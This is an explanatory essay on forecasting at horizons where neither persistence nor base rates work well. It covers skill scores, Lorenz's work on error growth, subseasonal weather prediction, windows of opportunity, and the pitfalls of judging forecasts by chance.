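# Forecasting at intermediate horizons, where neither momentum nor base rates work well

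## What is an intermediate horizon, and what does it mean for a forecast to have skill?

Forecasters can readily draw on current conditions and trends, and on how similar situations have usually turned out. Current conditions and trends are a good guide to the near future, and the usual outcome is often the best available forecast for the distant future. An intermediate horizon is the period in between, when current conditions and trends have lost most of their predictive value and the usual outcome leaves most of people's questions unanswered. For weather, this period begins about two weeks ahead, and meteorologists have measured it better than anyone else. Economists reach it within a few quarters. Technology forecasters probably face it too, including when they forecast what AI systems will be able to do in two to ten years.

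July 2026 was the warmest July in Oxford's long record, with a mean temperature of 21.4 °C, according to the Radcliffe Meteorological Station's *Monthly Summary of Weather at Oxford for July 2026* (2026). On the evening of 31 July, someone might have wanted to know what the weather there would be like the next day, what it would be like on 28 August, and what an average July is like.

Tomorrow's weather is easy to forecast. "Much like today" is already a decent answer, and the Met Office, Britain's weather service, issues a detailed forecast that improves on it. The average temperature for July is also easy to find. In Oxford it is 18.1 °C, the mean for 1991 to 2020 in the University of Oxford's *A Brief Summary of Oxford's Climate*. The weather on a particular day 16 to 30 days ahead is harder to forecast. For that period, according to the Met Office's *How to use our 14-day weather forecasts*,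 the text outlook gives only an indication of how the weather might change or differ from normal across the whole UK. A forecaster could use the long-term average for the time of year instead, but single days vary widely around it. Even monthly means vary, though less than single days do. Oxford's July mean was 17.5 °C in 2024, according to the station's *Monthly Summary of Weather at Oxford for July 2024* (2024), and 19.8 °C in 2025, according to its summary for that month.

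### Persistence, trend and base rate

The forecast horizon, or lead time, is the time between the date a forecast is issued and the event it predicts. A forecast issued on 31 July for 28 August has a horizon of 28 days. The *Forecaster User Guide* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) defines the medium range as up to day 15 and the sub-seasonal range as days 16 to 42, with seasonal forecasts covering later dates. Other studies use "subseasonal" for horizons of roughly two weeks to two months.

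Momentum is the information in the present state or the recent trend. One form is persistence, which assumes that either the present value or the present anomaly (its departure from the average for the time of year) will stay the same. The other is trend extrapolation, which assumes that the recent rate of change will continue.

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases (the reference class), or the long-run average of those cases. Meteorologists call their base rate climatology and usually take it from thirty years of observations. The Met Office's *User guidance for the UK three month outlook* gives an example in which a user picks a threshold for a "very cold winter" and finds that 20% of past winters fell below it. If the outlook then puts the chance for the coming winter at 30%, a very cold winter is more likely than the base rate but still unlikely.

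A single outcome can't settle which forecasting method is better. In August 2025, a base-rate forecast for July 2026 would have been 18.1 °C, a miss of 3.3 degrees. Persistence of the July 2025 value would have given 19.8 °C, a miss of 1.6. Trend extrapolation, adding the 2.3-degree rise from 2024 to 2025 once more, would have come closest, giving 22.1 °C and missing by 0.7. But the same rule now gives 23.0 °C for July 2027 and an implausible 27.8 °C for July 2030. For probabilities, the Met Office states in its guidance that no one can verify a forecast from one case. Forecasting centres therefore run their systems on large sets of past dates and score all the resulting forecasts.

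### Scoring against a simple rival

A raw score is hard to interpret, because some things are easy to forecast. Clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season are the standard joke. Skill corrects for this. The Australian research centre CAWCR defines it as the accuracy of a forecast relative to a reference forecast, generally an unskilled one such as chance, persistence or climatology. The general formula is:

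skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the reference forecast)

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. When a forecast gives probabilities for ordered categories, such as cold, average and mild, meteorologists often use a related formula, the ranked probability skill score (RPSS).

CAWCR offers a made-up year of daily rain forecasts that shows why the choice of reference forecast matters. The forecasts are right on 304 days out of 365, or 83%, but 260 of the days were dry, so a forecaster who said "dry" every morning would have been right 71% of the time. The forecasts are wrong on 61 days and the constant "dry" forecast on 105, which gives a skill of 1 − 61/105, or 0.42. The centre also scores the same forecasts against random chance, and there they get 0.61, because chance is right less often than a constant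 forecast of "dry".

The same thing happens with real data. In *WeatherBench*, a test set for machine-learning weather models, Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) computed two versions of climatology for the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up. One used a single average over all dates and had a typical error of 5.51 degrees. The other used a separate average for each calendar week and had an error of 3.50 degrees. ECMWF's main weather model, forecasting three days ahead, had an error of 1.36 degrees, which is a skill of 0.75 against the first average and 0.61 against the second. The first average is a poor reference because it ignores the seasons, so a model can show skill against it just by predicting that January will be colder than July. Measured skill therefore depends on the choice of reference class, and a forecaster can inflate it by choosing a weak one.

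The usual remedy is to require a forecast to beat both persistence and climatology. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) defines useful skill this way, as a lower error than either. Which of the two is harder to beat depends on the horizon. In the data of Rasp and colleagues, persistence and the weekly average are about equally good somewhere between one and two days ahead. For temperature near the ground, persistence is still more accurate at three days (3.00 degrees of error against 3.19) but less accurate by day five. *BharatBench* (2024) found that over India the two are about equally good at two to three days. According to Vipul Naik's *Lessons from weather forecasting and its history* (2014), no method consistently beat both until the end of the nineteenth century.

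### The point where neither is better

Simple algebra shows what happens around the crossing for a stable series, meaning one whose average and spread do not change over time. We measure the series as departures from its average, scaled so that the variance is 1. Let r be the correlation between the value now and the value on the target date. r is near 1 when the target date is close and falls towards 0 as the date moves further ahead.

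Forecasting the average means predicting a departure of zero, so the mean squared error is the variance, 1, at any horizon. Persistence forecasts the present departure. Its mean squared error is the variance of the present departure plus that of the target, minus twice their covariance, r, which gives 1 + 1 − 2r, or 2(1 − r). A blend forecasts a fraction b of the present departure, and its mean squared error is 1 − 2br + b². This is smallest when b equals r, where it equals 1 − r².

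| Correlation r | Persistence | Average | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At r = 0.5, persistence and the average each have an error of 1, while the blend has an error of 0.75. If today is four degrees warmer than usual, persistence forecasts four degrees above normal for the target date, the average forecasts normal, and the blend forecasts two degrees above normal. The blend's advantage over the better of the other two forecasts is largest at r = 0.5, where they tie. The blend barely improves on persistence at r = 0.9 or on the average at r = 0.1.

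A squared error of 0.75 means a typical miss about 13% smaller than the average's, which is a useful but modest gain. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows r. A long weather record gives a close estimate of r, but with a short record, or one from a system that has since changed, the estimate may be poor enough to erase the gain.

The 0.5 threshold also applies to weather models. According to an appendix to a forecasting guide from ECMWF (2015), a forecast has the same error as the climatological average when the correlation between forecast and observed anomalies falls to 50%. Further ahead, the error of a realistic model levels off 41% above that of the average. (The ratio of the two errors is the square root of 2, which matches the squared error of 2 for persistence when r is 0.) A model that keeps producing realistic storms after they stop matching the real ones therefore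 does worse than a forecast of the average. Its forecasts may still contain information, but someone has to adjust them towards the average to use it.

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, pointed out that meteorologists had known about the blend for some thirty years but had mostly ignored it when scoring forecasts. At r = 0.5, a forecaster who halves today's anomaly can report a skill of 0.25 against either persistence or climatology, but has zero skill against the blend. Researchers did adopt the tougher standard for forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Lloyd-Hughes et al. (2004) describe a statistical model that combines persistence, recent trend and climatology, which its developers built as a "no skill" control for more elaborate models.

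### Why the range is weeks for some things and years for others

The intermediate range depends on how fast r falls, or loosely, how quickly the system's later states stop resembling its present one, rather than on a fixed number of days or years. In the seasonal forecasts that Barnston et al. (2010) describe, sea temperature anomalies outside the tropics fade with an e-folding time of three months, so about 37% of an anomaly is left after three months. If r falls at the same steady proportional rate, it reaches 0.5 after about two months. In the atmosphere, r falls to 0.5 in a day or two.

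The intermediate range begins when even good methods of forecasting from present conditions are losing skill. For weather, it starts at two weeks. Persistence is only the crudest of these methods. A physical model starts from the same observations but calculates how the air will move, so it stays useful long after "same as today" has failed. How long depends on the size of the feature being forecast. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* puts the limit at around day 2 for small systems and fronts, day 4 for cyclones and day 8 for the long planetary waves that shape weather regimes.

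Economic forecast horizons are usually measured in quarters. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Time Span of Forecasts and Predictive Accuracy*, compared several sets of American forecasts from 1947 to 1963. In one set of industrial production forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.83 for the first three months, 0.40 for the next three and 0.18 for the three after that. It then rose to about 0.33, but the set had only 13 forecasts, so the rise may be noise. Zarnowitz suspected that forecasters were often just projecting a growth rate. They showed no significant ability to predict turning points several months ahead. Economists now use the term "content horizon" for the longest horizon at which a forecast still beats the historical average.

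For technology, the unit is perhaps the year. Factories, research programmes and installed machines change slowly, which suggests a long memory. The choice of a year is tentative, because hardly anyone has a record of comparable technology forecasts long enough to estimate r.

### When the base rate itself goes wrong

The discussion so far has assumed a stable system, where the base rate does not become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. For example, the July average is as good a forecast for July 2030 as for July 2027. The only difficulty at intermediate horizons is that few methods beat the base rate.

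People also use "intermediate" for a harder situation, in which the system is growing or changing and the base rate may be wrong. British weather is already a mild example. The National Oceanography Centre (2026) reports that the UK was 0.51 °C warmer in 2016–2025 than in 1991–2020, the period now used as normal, and the Met Office's *Climate extremes are becoming the new 'normal' for the UK* gives a warming rate of around 0.25 °C per decade since the 1980s. If the average has moved by d standard deviations since the reference period, the squared error of the base rate rises from 1 to 1 + d². The July 2026 anomaly of 3.3 degrees was between two and three standard deviations, so one standard deviation for an Oxford July is between 1.1 and 1.65 degrees. A shift of half a degree then adds roughly a tenth to a fifth to the squared error, though this estimate is rough because it applies a national,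 all-year figure to one city's Julys. Climatology is still useful with an error of that size, and forecasters can reduce the error by using recent years or adding the trend.

Growing quantities are harder to forecast. Suppose some measure of a technology has doubled every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Its historical average, 6.2, is useless as a forecast of next year's value. Persistence gives 16, which is also too low. That leaves extrapolating the trend, and the accuracy of that forecast depends on how long the trend lasts. Five more years of yearly doubling would multiply the present value by 32, but if the doubling time lengthened to two years, the multiple would be a little under 6.

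The standard fix is to forecast the growth rate instead of the level. GDP has no stable average, but its growth rate roughly does, so the table above applies to growth. Forecasters can rely on the recent rate at short horizons and give more weight to the long-run average at longer ones. Whether this works for a technology depends on whether its growth rate has a long-run average. If the only data come from a boom, the base rate has to come from other technologies, and forecasters can reasonably disagree about which ones are comparable.

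In another post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, Naik made an early, informal attempt to match forecasting methods to horizons. Forecasting the present is a matter of measurement. For the very near future, forecasters assume persistence, ask people about their plans and correct for known exceptions. For example, the restaurants open in Chicago tomorrow are mostly those open today, unless tomorrow is a festival. Somewhat further ahead, people react to one another and persistence fails. Naik thought formal models and simulations do best at this range, which extends to about five days for weather and two or three quarters for GDP. Beyond that, the models fail too. Medium-term forecasts have to rely on general knowledge of the field, such as which forces restore balance and how large a market could get, and, in what may be rare cases, on trend extrapolation. In the long term, even the dates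 become too vague to forecast, and forecasters can only describe what is plausible.

The scheme is useful because it sorts by method, so the same label can cover ten days of weather and ten years of industry. But it does not distinguish between the two kinds of "intermediate". For weather, Naik's medium term is climatology, which is reliable but uninformative. For new companies and government policies, which Naik also puts in the medium term, there may be no settled average to use.

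Naik also guessed that better forecasting would be most useful in the medium term, because people would have time to prepare or change course and would still be around to see the result and reward whoever got it right. The first reason is persuasive, but it doesn't show that anyone can make good medium-term forecasts, and the record of past forecasts is of limited help. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, looked into past long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to judge and that most could not be compared with a baseline. Without that comparison, nobody can work out how much skill the forecasts had, however many of them came true.

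## Why do weather forecasts lose most of their skill after two weeks?

Every weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. That estimate always contains errors, which grow as the forecast runs. After about two weeks, the forecast for a given day is little closer to the real weather than a random day from the same season would be. The ocean and other slow-changing parts of the climate system still influence the weather after that, but they only slightly change the odds for any single week.

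### How a small error grows

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out much of the explanation for this loss of skill. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) identified the cause as instability, meaning that two nearly identical states of the atmosphere, obeying the same laws, eventually evolve into very different ones. Observations can't show which of many nearly identical states is the real one, so forecasters can't tell which of the very different later states will occur.

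In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, Lorenz (1982) measured how fast forecast errors grow, using ECMWF forecasts for 100 days in the winter of 1980–81. He compared pairs of forecasts for the same date, issued a day or more apart. Both used the same equations and differed only in their starting point, so the gap between them showed how fast an error would grow if the model were perfect. He measured the gap in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, roughly 5.5 kilometres up, which varies with the large weather systems. The smallest average gap, 25 metres, took about 3.5 days to double. Larger gaps grew more slowly and levelled off near 110 metres, the typical difference between two model states picked at random.

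Lorenz fitted a simple equation to this growth, where E is the error and t is time:

dE/dt = aE − bE²

While E is small, the first term dominates and the error grows by a nearly constant percentage each day. The second term slows the growth as E rises and stops it when E reaches a/b. The best fit gave a limit of about 110 metres and a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors. On this curve, an error of 10 metres grows to 18, 31, 49, 68, 84 and 95 metres at successive intervals of 2.4 days.

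The forecast becomes less accurate than the historical average well before its error levels off. The 41% ratio given earlier implies that the average would be off by about 78 metres here, and a forecast that starts with an error of 10 metres exceeds that after 11 days.

The errors of the real forecasts grew about twice as fast as the gaps between forecasts, because the model was imperfect. Lorenz concluded that better models could make ten-day forecasts at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. Vitart and Robertson (2019), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on subseasonal prediction, report that ten-day forecasts had become as accurate as seven-day forecasts were in the early 1980s. Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applies Lorenz's method to recent ECMWF forecasts.

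### Why better observations gain so little time

Suppose that better instruments halve the starting error, from 10 metres to 5. After one doubling time the error is back to about 10 metres, and from then on the forecast deteriorates just as the old one did. The improvement has delayed the same decline by about two and a half days. Lorenz's fitted curve gives these times for a forecast with a perfect model:

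| Starting error | Days until the forecast is no better than the average |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 8.3 |
| 10 m | 11.0 |
| 5 m | 13.6 |
| 2.5 m | 16.1 |

Making the observing system eight times as accurate therefore extends useful forecasts by less than eight days. Each further halving of the error is likely to cost more than the last one, but extend forecasts by no more than the last one did.

Even this may be too hopeful, because the models of the time left out the smallest features of the weather. Errors in thunderstorms and dust whirls double in hours or minutes, and no global network is likely to observe these features in detail. Lorenz argued in 1975 that these errors reach their full size within a fraction of a day and then spread to larger scales. After a day or so, they produce errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind across the large weather systems,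 even if forecasters observed those systems perfectly. These larger-scale errors then double about every three days. He concluded that day-to-day forecasting has an absolute limit of "a few weeks".

*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates the argument with round numbers. A weather model divides the air into boxes and treats each box as uniform. Suppose a model forecasts well for seven days, and its builders halve the width of the boxes so that it can represent smaller features. If errors in those features double twice as fast, the change adds only 3.5 days. Each further halving adds half as much as the one before, so the total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which approaches 14 days however small the boxes become.

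The series shows how a limit could arise, but the 14-day figure depends on the numbers chosen for the illustration. According to Palmer, nobody knew as of 2024 whether the equations of fluid motion strictly imply such a limit. Small features may also matter less in practice than they do in the series. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms in which the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggested that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit forecasts of weather systems, even without errors spreading up from the smallest eddies. If so, better large-scale observations would improve forecasts more than Palmer's series implies.

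### Two kinds of predictability, and the gap between them

Besides the atmosphere's starting state, forecasts can use conditions that change more slowly, such as sea temperature, which Lorenz also considered in his 1975 paper. If average weather differs between patterns of sea temperature, a forecaster who knows the pattern can predict the average for that pattern instead of the general average. This works for as long as the sea pattern is predictable, and because the sea changes slowly, assuming that the pattern will persist is often enough. Ice sheets change even more slowly, and Lorenz remarked that a forecaster could say with near certainty that the next ice age will not have begun a century from now.

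Meteorologists often describe these as two kinds of predictability. The first comes from the starting state of the atmosphere and the second from slowly changing conditions such as ocean temperature, soil moisture and snow cover. They credit the distinction to Lorenz, although he defined it differently. He counted any prediction of events in time order as the first kind, including a forecast of next winter from sea temperature. His second kind covered questions such as how the climate would differ with twice as much carbon dioxide, whether or not that ever happens. The later usage is more convenient for forecasters, but it can mislead because modern seasonal systems simulate the ocean and the atmosphere together. The ocean's condition is therefore part of the starting state too, though its influence fades more slowly.

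The *Subseasonal to Seasonal Prediction Research Implementation Plan* (WWRP/WCRP, 2012) gives the usual explanation for why forecasts are weak between two weeks and two months ahead. By then the forecast has lost much of the information in the atmosphere's starting state, but the time is still too short for changes in the ocean to have a strong influence. A few slow phenomena still provide some skill, including the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a pulse of tropical rain that moves eastward over several weeks.

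In Vitart and Robertson's account, early attempts to forecast this range went badly, and it became known as the "predictability desert". In 1983, Miyakoda and colleagues showed that one-month model forecasts could reproduce the stalled weather pattern that had brought snow to Florida in 1977. Many forecasting centres then ran their own trials. ECMWF produced two 31-day forecasts a month from April 1985 to January 1989. Such forecasts had some skill against climatology after day 10. But in an ECMWF trial they were not significantly better than assuming that the pattern in the ordinary medium-range forecast would persist, and the centre did not start a regular service.

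In 1994, Anderson and Van den Dool found that an American model did no better than a no-skill control after 12 days. They also showed that some of the forecasts that had caused the excitement could have been good by chance. Vitart and Robertson write that these results reinforced the idea of a desert for many years. The word "desert" dates back at least to the 2012 plan, which used it to describe an opinion that was already long-standing. Richter and Joseph used it again in an October 2025 article in the earth science magazine Eos, and described forecasts three to four weeks ahead as still inconsistent.

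### Why a season can be easier to forecast than a week

ECMWF began issuing seasonal forecasts in 1997, seven years before it issued the shorter-range monthly ones. The difficulty of a forecast depends on what it predicts as well as how far ahead it reaches. Martin's *Forecasting for the In-Between* points out that seasonal forecasts predict only averages over a month or longer, whereas people usually want to know the actual weather two or three weeks ahead.

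Suppose each week's temperature, measured as a departure from normal, is the sum of a slow signal and noise. The signal, perhaps from a warm ocean, has a variance of 0.1 and stays the same for 12 weeks. The noise has a variance of 0.9 and is independent from one week to the next. Averaging over n of those weeks leaves the signal unchanged but divides the variance of the noise by n, because warm and cold weeks partly cancel.

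| Period averaged | Variance of signal | Variance of noise | Signal's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 4 weeks | 0.1 | 0.225 | 31% |
| 12 weeks | 0.1 | 0.075 | 57% |

A forecaster who knows the signal exactly can explain 10% of the variance of a single week and about 57% of the variance of the 12-week mean. Compared with forecasting the historical average, this reduces the typical error by about 5% for the single week and 35% for the 12-week mean.

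The forecaster has the same information in both cases. Knowing the signal reduces the squared error by 0.1 whether the target is a single week or a twelve-week average, and the percentage reduction is larger for the average only because averaging reduces the noise. A forecast for week 10 alone would be no better than one for week 3. So part of the gap between weather forecasts and seasonal forecasts comes from the difference in what they are asked to predict. A seasonal forecast is still little help to a farmer who needs a dry third week, since the seasonal average doesn't show which weeks will be dry.

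Averaging works less well in the real atmosphere than in the example, because neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other, so their noise cancels more slowly, and the slow signal drifts during the season. Forecasters also have to estimate the signal, which Lorenz expected to be hard. The weather under any one sea pattern varies far more than the average weather differs between patterns, so a small sample can easily give the wrong estimate of that difference.

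ECMWF describes forecasting the weather on a particular day beyond two weeks as extremely challenging, if not impossible, but forecasts of weekly averages can remain skillful for longer. *The WWRP/WCRP S2S Project and Its Achievements* (Vitart, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) scored 308 sets of real-time forecasts from 2018 to 2023. For weekly mean temperature north of 30°N, several models still beat climatology for days 26 to 32.

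### How firm is the limit?

Estimates of how far ahead the weather on individual days can be forecast have slowly risen. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model. Among the later studies it lists, Zhang and colleagues put the limit for middle latitudes at about 15 days, assuming forecasters could cut errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of their current size. Other researchers ran pairs of nearly identical simulations in models detailed enough to represent storm clouds. The differences within each pair levelled off after 17 days in middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging an ensemble of many runs from slightly different starting points removes part of the random error, which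 gives forecasts some skill up to about 23 days.

These figures measure different things, which explains some of the spread between 15 and 23 days. Hoskins (2012), in *Predictability Beyond the Deterministic Limit*, doubts that a single limit is the right idea, because some skill may be possible at every range from hours to decades.

Vonich and Hakim produced forecasts that stayed skilful for at least 33 days, but these were hindcasts (forecasts run for past dates), and the method used the known outcome. They started from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a date in 2020 and ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They compared the run with the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the model again. After many rounds, they had a starting state from which GraphCast followed the real weather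 closely.

They did this for 732 starting times, fitting the first 14 days of each forecast. The error at day 10 fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted 32 days. In those runs, the correlation with the observed 500-millibar height stayed above 0.6, a common threshold for useful skill, until day 27.5 and remained statistically significant until day 33.

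Nearly all of those 33 days therefore lie inside the period the researchers used to choose the starting state. The runs fitted to only 14 days better show what happens beyond the period of known outcomes. Their errors began to grow again at about the rate of an ordinary forecast near its start, and their advantage over the unadjusted runs disappeared near day 30. That is about 16 days after the last weather the method used, close to the conventional limit.

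The experiment does show that suitable starting states exist. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, and a starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it was adjusted to reproduce, so the fit was not trivial. Vonich and Hakim infer that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least a month and that errors in small features affect it only weakly.

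GraphCast is an awkward model for testing that inference. The version used in the experiment had a grid spacing of one degree, about 110 kilometres at the equator, and small errors in it do not grow rapidly at first, as they do in detailed physical models. Palmer describes the same fault in Pangu-Weather, another machine-learning model. When Selz and Craig divided the starting errors by 1,000, the errors grew rapidly in a physical model but not in Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim reply that their runs matched real weather, not just another run of the model. That is fair, but the adjustments could have achieved the match partly by cancelling GraphCast's own faults.

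They tested for this by giving the 732 adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. At day 4, the average error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some individual forecasts got worse. The improvement was probably smaller partly because some corrections suited only GraphCast. The transfer also discarded information, because GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart, while Pangu-Weather accepts only one and does not use vertical wind or rainfall. Fitting the data to Pangu-Weather's finer grid added further errors. The 21% reduction is evidence that some of the adjustments corrected real errors in the starting state, but it doesn't show how much of the original gain was genuine. The comparison did not extend past day 14, so it provides no evidence of skill at a month.

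A forecaster working in real time faces a harder problem, because the outcome that guided every adjustment has not happened yet. The adjustments also had to become finer as the fitted period grew. Vonich and Hakim used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which carries about seven significant digits, for periods up to 14 days and switched to 64-bit arithmetic for longer ones. Weather instruments are far less precise than that. They also do not yet have a way to find such starting states without knowing the future.

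## Can forecasters tell in advance which forecasts will be good?

Forecasters sometimes can, by recognising when the present state is one that tends to produce good forecasts. Meteorologists call such a state a window of opportunity.

Mariotti, Baggett and colleagues argued in *Windows of Opportunity for Skillful Forecasts Subseasonal to Seasonal and Beyond* (2020) that skill beyond two weeks is intermittent. A five-day forecast always gains something from the observed state of the atmosphere, but a four-week forecast may gain only when some slower process is under way and affects the region in question. Forecasting centres nevertheless tend to score both by averaging over all dates in two or three decades of hindcasts. Average skill near zero can hide a few good forecasts among many worthless ones, so centres may have discarded some that were useful.

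A forecast with low average skill can be much better in some weeks than in others. In the slow-signal example from the previous section, a signal with a variance of 0.1 gave a skill of 0.10 for a single week. Suppose instead that the signal is absent in four weeks out of five, and in the fifth it shifts the temperature up or down by 0.71 standard deviations. The signal's average variance is still 0.1 and the overall skill is still 0.10, but skill is zero in the four ordinary weeks and 0.36 in the fifth. If the shift is upwards, the chance of a week in the warmest third of the record rises from 33% to about 61%. That is enough to act on for some purposes, though a forecast of "warm" would still be wrong about two times in five.

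### Where the windows come from

Three of the best-known sources of windows are the Madden-Julian Oscillation, sudden stratospheric warmings and soil moisture.

The Madden-Julian Oscillation takes 30 to 60 days to carry its rain eastward along the equator. Its storms heat the air above them, which sets off waves that travel towards the poles and alter the weather outside the tropics one to two weeks later. A forecaster who knows where the rain is today knows something about North American weather a week or two from now, and can look further ahead by forecasting where the rain will go. Vitart and colleagues report that operational models predict the oscillation two to four weeks ahead, and that this range grew by an average of three days between 2015 and 2023. *The role of the oceans for subseasonal prediction* (2026) reports that forecasts of the oscillation beyond day seven were significantly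 better when the model let the atmosphere and ocean influence each other. But the oscillation is not always active, and its effects on North America are strongest when rainfall is above normal over the Indian Ocean and below normal over the western Pacific, or the reverse.

In winter, strong westerly winds circle the North Pole in the stratosphere, the layer above most weather. About every other year, waves from below push this polar vortex off the pole or split it in two, and the air there warms sharply within days, an event called a sudden stratospheric warming. The disturbance then moves down and shifts the jet stream for weeks or months, typically bringing cold to Eurasia and the eastern United States and wet weather to southern Europe. The effect lasts because the stratosphere recovers mainly by exchanging heat through radiation, which takes several weeks. Models can predict the warming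 only one or two weeks ahead, according to Vitart and colleagues, but once forecasters see that it has happened, they can expect better forecasts for weeks 3 to 6 in some regions.

Soil moisture affects the air because wet ground cools it by evaporation, while over dry ground more of the sun's energy heats it directly. Mariotti and colleagues give three conditions for this to help a forecast:

- The atmosphere must respond to changes in the soil.
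- Soil moisture must vary enough to cause a noticeable response.
- The anomaly must last until the forecast date.

The Great Plains of North America, the Sahel and the Indus basin meet the first two conditions. Anomalies tend to last longest in dry regions, but if a desert's soil is nearly always dry, observing that it is dry adds almost nothing to the seasonal average. The response can also change abruptly. Vitart and colleagues describe local soil moisture thresholds below which maximum temperatures become far more sensitive to further drying.

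### Reading confidence from the forecast itself

Forecasters can also look for unusually predictable periods without knowing what causes them. The closer together the runs in an ensemble stay, the less small errors in the starting state matter, and the more confident the forecaster can be. This works only if the ensemble is reliable, meaning that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A model that leaves out some source of uncertainty can produce runs that agree closely but are all wrong.

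Vitart and colleagues checked ECMWF's winter 2017–18 forecasts of the west–east wind about 1.5 kilometres up. In week 4, the correlation between the ensemble's spread and the size of the eventual error was 0.59, so spread accounted for about a third of the variation in error. They also calculated the spread from two separate subsets of the runs, and the two results had a correlation of about 0.5, so the differences in spread were not just an accident of which runs the ensemble contained. This is encouraging, but it covers one variable in one winter. A small spread also does not guarantee that a forecast will beat the historical average, which is accurate too where the weather varies little.

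Statistical models can also help identify good forecasts in advance. A linear inverse model estimates from past data how patterns of weather and sea temperature grow, fade and turn into one another, and treats everything else as noise. It can calculate which starting patterns should lead to large, predictable changes. Breeden, Albers and colleagues used such a model in *The spring minimum in subseasonal 2-meter temperature forecast skill over North America* to pick the 20% of forecasts whose starting conditions most closely matched one of these patterns. Those forecasts were often more skilful than the full set, both three to four and five to six weeks ahead. The method worked best in winter and summer and worst in spring, when the predictable signal was weakest.

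### Do operational forecasts gain in these windows?

A link in the real climate helps forecasters who use a physical model only if the model reproduces it. Specq and Batté (2022), in *Do subseasonal forecasts take advantage of Madden-Julian oscillation windows of opportunity?*, tested this for heavy tropical rain between November and April. They used observations to find where heavy rain became more likely after the oscillation had been in a given position, then checked whether ECMWF's hindcasts were better in those cases. By week 2, the hindcasts were better in only a limited number of areas, mostly in the western Pacific and Africa. Elsewhere the model put the oscillation's effects in the wrong place, lost the signal or gave too many false alarms.

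That result is discouraging, because the oscillation acts most directly in the tropics and week 2 is barely into the difficult range. But it comes from one forecasting system and one demanding target. Vitart and colleagues found a similar weakness outside the tropics, where every model they reviewed made the oscillation's effects on distant weather too small. They call such weak links a major hurdle, although they also cite work by Kent and colleagues suggesting that the damage to monthly forecasts of one important Atlantic pattern may be modest. The evidence for stratospheric warmings is better. Studies of operational models have found that forecasts of both ordinary surface weather and extremes are more skillful after warmings, though only in certain regions.

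Simple statistical forecasts sometimes do better than physical models. Mariotti and colleagues describe one by Mundhenk and colleagues for atmospheric rivers, the bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the US west coast. It used only the state of the Madden-Julian Oscillation and the direction of the stratospheric winds over the equator, which reverse in a cycle of about 28 months. For certain combinations of the two, it had skill up to five weeks ahead, compared with about two weeks for physical models predicting similar things. Mariotti and colleagues take this as a sign that the physical models can improve, though some of the combinations may have succeeded by chance.

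### How chance can create a window

Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that restricting attention to windows shrinks the sample, especially for rare events. Stratospheric warmings happen about every other year, so a 20-year set of hindcasts contains around ten. Suppose a researcher checks whether the weeks after each warming were colder than normal in a region where warmings make no difference. The chance of eight or more cold outcomes in ten is 5.5%. If the researcher checks 20 independent regions like this, the chance that at least one has eight or more is about two in three. The weeks after a warming would then look like a window for forecasting that region, and it might not be hard to think of a physical explanation.

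Sorting forecasts by score to find what the best ones had in common is riskier still, because the top fifth will look good even if the whole set is worthless. Mariotti and colleagues cite studies in which models predicted large departures from normal more skilfully than small ones. But a forecaster learns the size of the departure only afterwards, so this helps only if the model gives some sign of it beforehand.

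For a fair test, researchers need to decide in advance on a rule for declaring a window, and the rule must use only information available when the forecast is issued. They then apply it to dates not used to choose it and count every window it declares, including the failures. Forecasts made during the same stratospheric warming share much of their evidence, so they should not count as independent successes.

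How good a forecast looks also depends on the reference forecast it is compared with. After a warming, the average of all winters is a weak benchmark, because anyone with the records could use the average of past winters that had a warming. A model that beats only the average of all winters has identified a time when forecasts really can be better than usual, but it adds nothing to a table of past cases.

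Instead of declaring windows of high predictability, a centre can issue a forecast every week and adjust its probabilities to match the historical frequencies whenever there is no signal. Users then see a window as a departure from the usual odds. Mariotti and colleagues object that this kind of adjustment may understate the odds during windows. A separate adjustment for windows could correct that, but forecasters would have to estimate it from far fewer cases.

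### Five-year growth forecasts from similar countries

*The heterogeneous dynamics of economic complexity* (Cristelli, Tacchella and Pietronero, 2015) applied a similar approach to economic growth. It adapted the method of analogues, which Lorenz had introduced for weather. The forecaster looks for past states that resemble the present one and sees what happened next. *A dynamical systems approach to gross domestic product forecasting* (Tacchella, Mazzilli and Pietronero, 2018) then used the idea to forecast growth in GDP per person over five years.

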